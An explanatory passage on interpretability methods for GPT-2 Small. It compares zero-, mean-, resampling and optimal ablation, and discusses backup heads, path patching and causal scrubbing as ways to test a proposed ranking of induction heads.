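*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that zero-ablation removes a head's average output as well as the part that varies from prompt to prompt. If a head adds much the same vector to every prompt, setting its output to zero could disrupt later layers even though the vector contains no information about the prompt.

Head 1.3 could be such a case, because a head that always attends to the start of the text may have a nearly constant output. Head 11.0 could be another, because its average output would act as a fixed adjustment to the logits. Huang acknowledges that part of the measured effects could come from this kind of disruption, and did not repeat the experiment with mean-ablation. If 1.3 and 11.0 fell sharply in a ranking based on mean-ablation, most of their measured effect would have come from removing their average output.

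*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component supplied about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. For example, if a head was copying "blue" and the researcher replaces its output with the one it gave on a prompt where it was copying "salt", the model loses "blue" (deletion) and gains "salt" (spoofing).

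To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction on prompt $x$, $M(x, a)$ is its prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from different constants. Any additional damage from another such method must therefore come from spoofing.

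The comparison of methods used GPT-2 Small and the two-name sentences from Wang and colleagues. The benchmark was counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different random names.

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
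| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero-ablation was therefore due to spoofing. Zero-ablation also agreed least with the benchmark, which is a good reason to check Huang's ranking with another method. But the tasks differ, so the table can't show which of Huang's five heads would change rank.

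Zero-ablation can also make a mechanism look larger than it is. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that reducing models to the parts needed for one task meant keeping more components when the rest were set to zero than when they were replaced with their averages.

No alternative to zero-ablation is best in every case. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) tested several in language and vision models. Each could do the least damage, depending on the model and setting, but resampling, which substitutes outputs from other inputs, usually did the most. *Thinking Sparks!* kept zero-ablation because the versions of mean-ablation it tried often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads under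 zero-ablation, which switches them off completely.

Mean-ablation also depends on which prompts are averaged. In Huang's task, an average over the copying prompts would preserve anything they all share, including a signal that a phrase is being repeated. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by averaging over sentences with three different names, so that the average wouldn't indicate that a name had appeared twice. For Huang's task, the average should come from prompts of the same length in which no word is repeated.

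### Backup heads

Removing a head can also change what other heads do. Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 Small (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) that attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Removing all three reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the other name by only 5%, although the researchers had expected it to ruin the model's performance.

Other heads had changed their contributions. Some that had helped only slightly became the main contributors, and Wang and colleagues called eight of them backup heads. Four of the eight attended and wrote much like the original three, while the other four varied in their behavior. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the correct name's logit, began to help. Wang and colleagues suggest that this resilience comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a model, but they didn't test this.

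In Huang's experiment, removing head 5.5 might likewise do little because other heads respond by copying more.

One remedy is to remove heads in sets. Wang and colleagues did this in GPT-2 Small after mean-ablating all the heads outside their proposed mechanism. Removing heads 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9 as well left a logit difference of 2.12 between the names, and also removing 5.5 lowered it to 0.97. Similarly, removing the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 left a difference of 1.66, and also removing 0.10 lowered it to 0.60.

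The 144 heads can form about 481 million sets of five, so testing every set isn't possible. Testing heads with similar roles together is a sensible start, but it can miss combinations. When Wang and colleagues removed sets chosen by role or at random, their account of the mechanism appeared complete. But when they built sets one head at a time, always adding the head with the largest effect from a random sample, they found groups of heads with different roles whose removal affected the full model and the proposed mechanism very differently.

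### Following one path through the model

Path patching can show how much of an early head's effect passes through the induction heads. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used it on a two-layer model to find out how a group of first-layer heads affected one second-layer head. In outline, the method was:

1. Mean-ablate the first-layer heads and save the output of the second-layer head.
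2. Run the model again with nothing ablated, but substitute the saved output for that of the second-layer head.

In the second run, the first-layer heads' own outputs are back to normal, so the change comes only from their effect on that head.

The same method would work for Huang's five induction heads. A researcher could ablate head 0.7, save the outputs of 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10, and substitute them into a normal run. If this lowered the log-probability of the right word almost as much as ablating 0.7 does, most of 0.7's effect would pass through the induction heads.

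There is some reason to doubt that it would. Wang and colleagues traced which heads help the induction heads find their target in sentences with two names, and the main ones were the previous-token heads 4.11 and 2.2. They found head 0.10 by following a different path, which leads to later heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Those paths may not matter in the same way on a list of four words.

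### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test because it checks an explanation of how a head works, not only whether the head matters. The researcher states which inputs to the head are important, replaces all the others with values from an unrelated text, and measures how well the model performs. If the explanation is right, the replacements should not reduce performance.

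Researchers took a model with two layers of eight heads each and no MLP blocks, and replaced the outputs of its two induction heads with those heads' outputs on unrelated texts. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on predictions where induction was likely to help. Someone running an ordinary ablation study could have stopped at this result and concluded that the heads were important.

They went on to test the standard two-head account of induction. They kept only the current token as input to the queries, the previous-token head's output as input to the keys, and the token being copied as input to the values. They replaced the rest and calculated how much of the 0.053 difference in loss they recovered:

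| Explanation | Testing queries only | Testing keys only | Testing values only | Testing all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Revised account | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account worked well for values but poorly for queries, and it recovered only about a third of the difference when the researchers tested all its claims at once. The revised account lets the keys and queries depend on the last three tokens. It also includes the usual effects of the other first-layer heads, some of which attend mostly to copies of the current token and so change that token's representation predictably.

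A high percentage doesn't prove that an explanation is complete, because replacing inputs can improve a prediction by accident, and these gains can offset losses elsewhere. The percentage can even exceed 100%. Because the replacements are resampled outputs, they can introduce spoofing as well as remove information.

Still, the revised account suggests how head 0.10 could play a real part in copying. Like the first-layer heads in the small model, it attends strongly to the current token, so GPT-2 Small's induction heads may have come to depend on what it adds to each token's representation. A scrubbing test could keep 0.10's normal output only where it feeds the five leading induction heads and replace it everywhere else with its output from an unrelated prompt. If the model still copied the fourth word as well as before, 0.10's contribution to this task would come through those heads.
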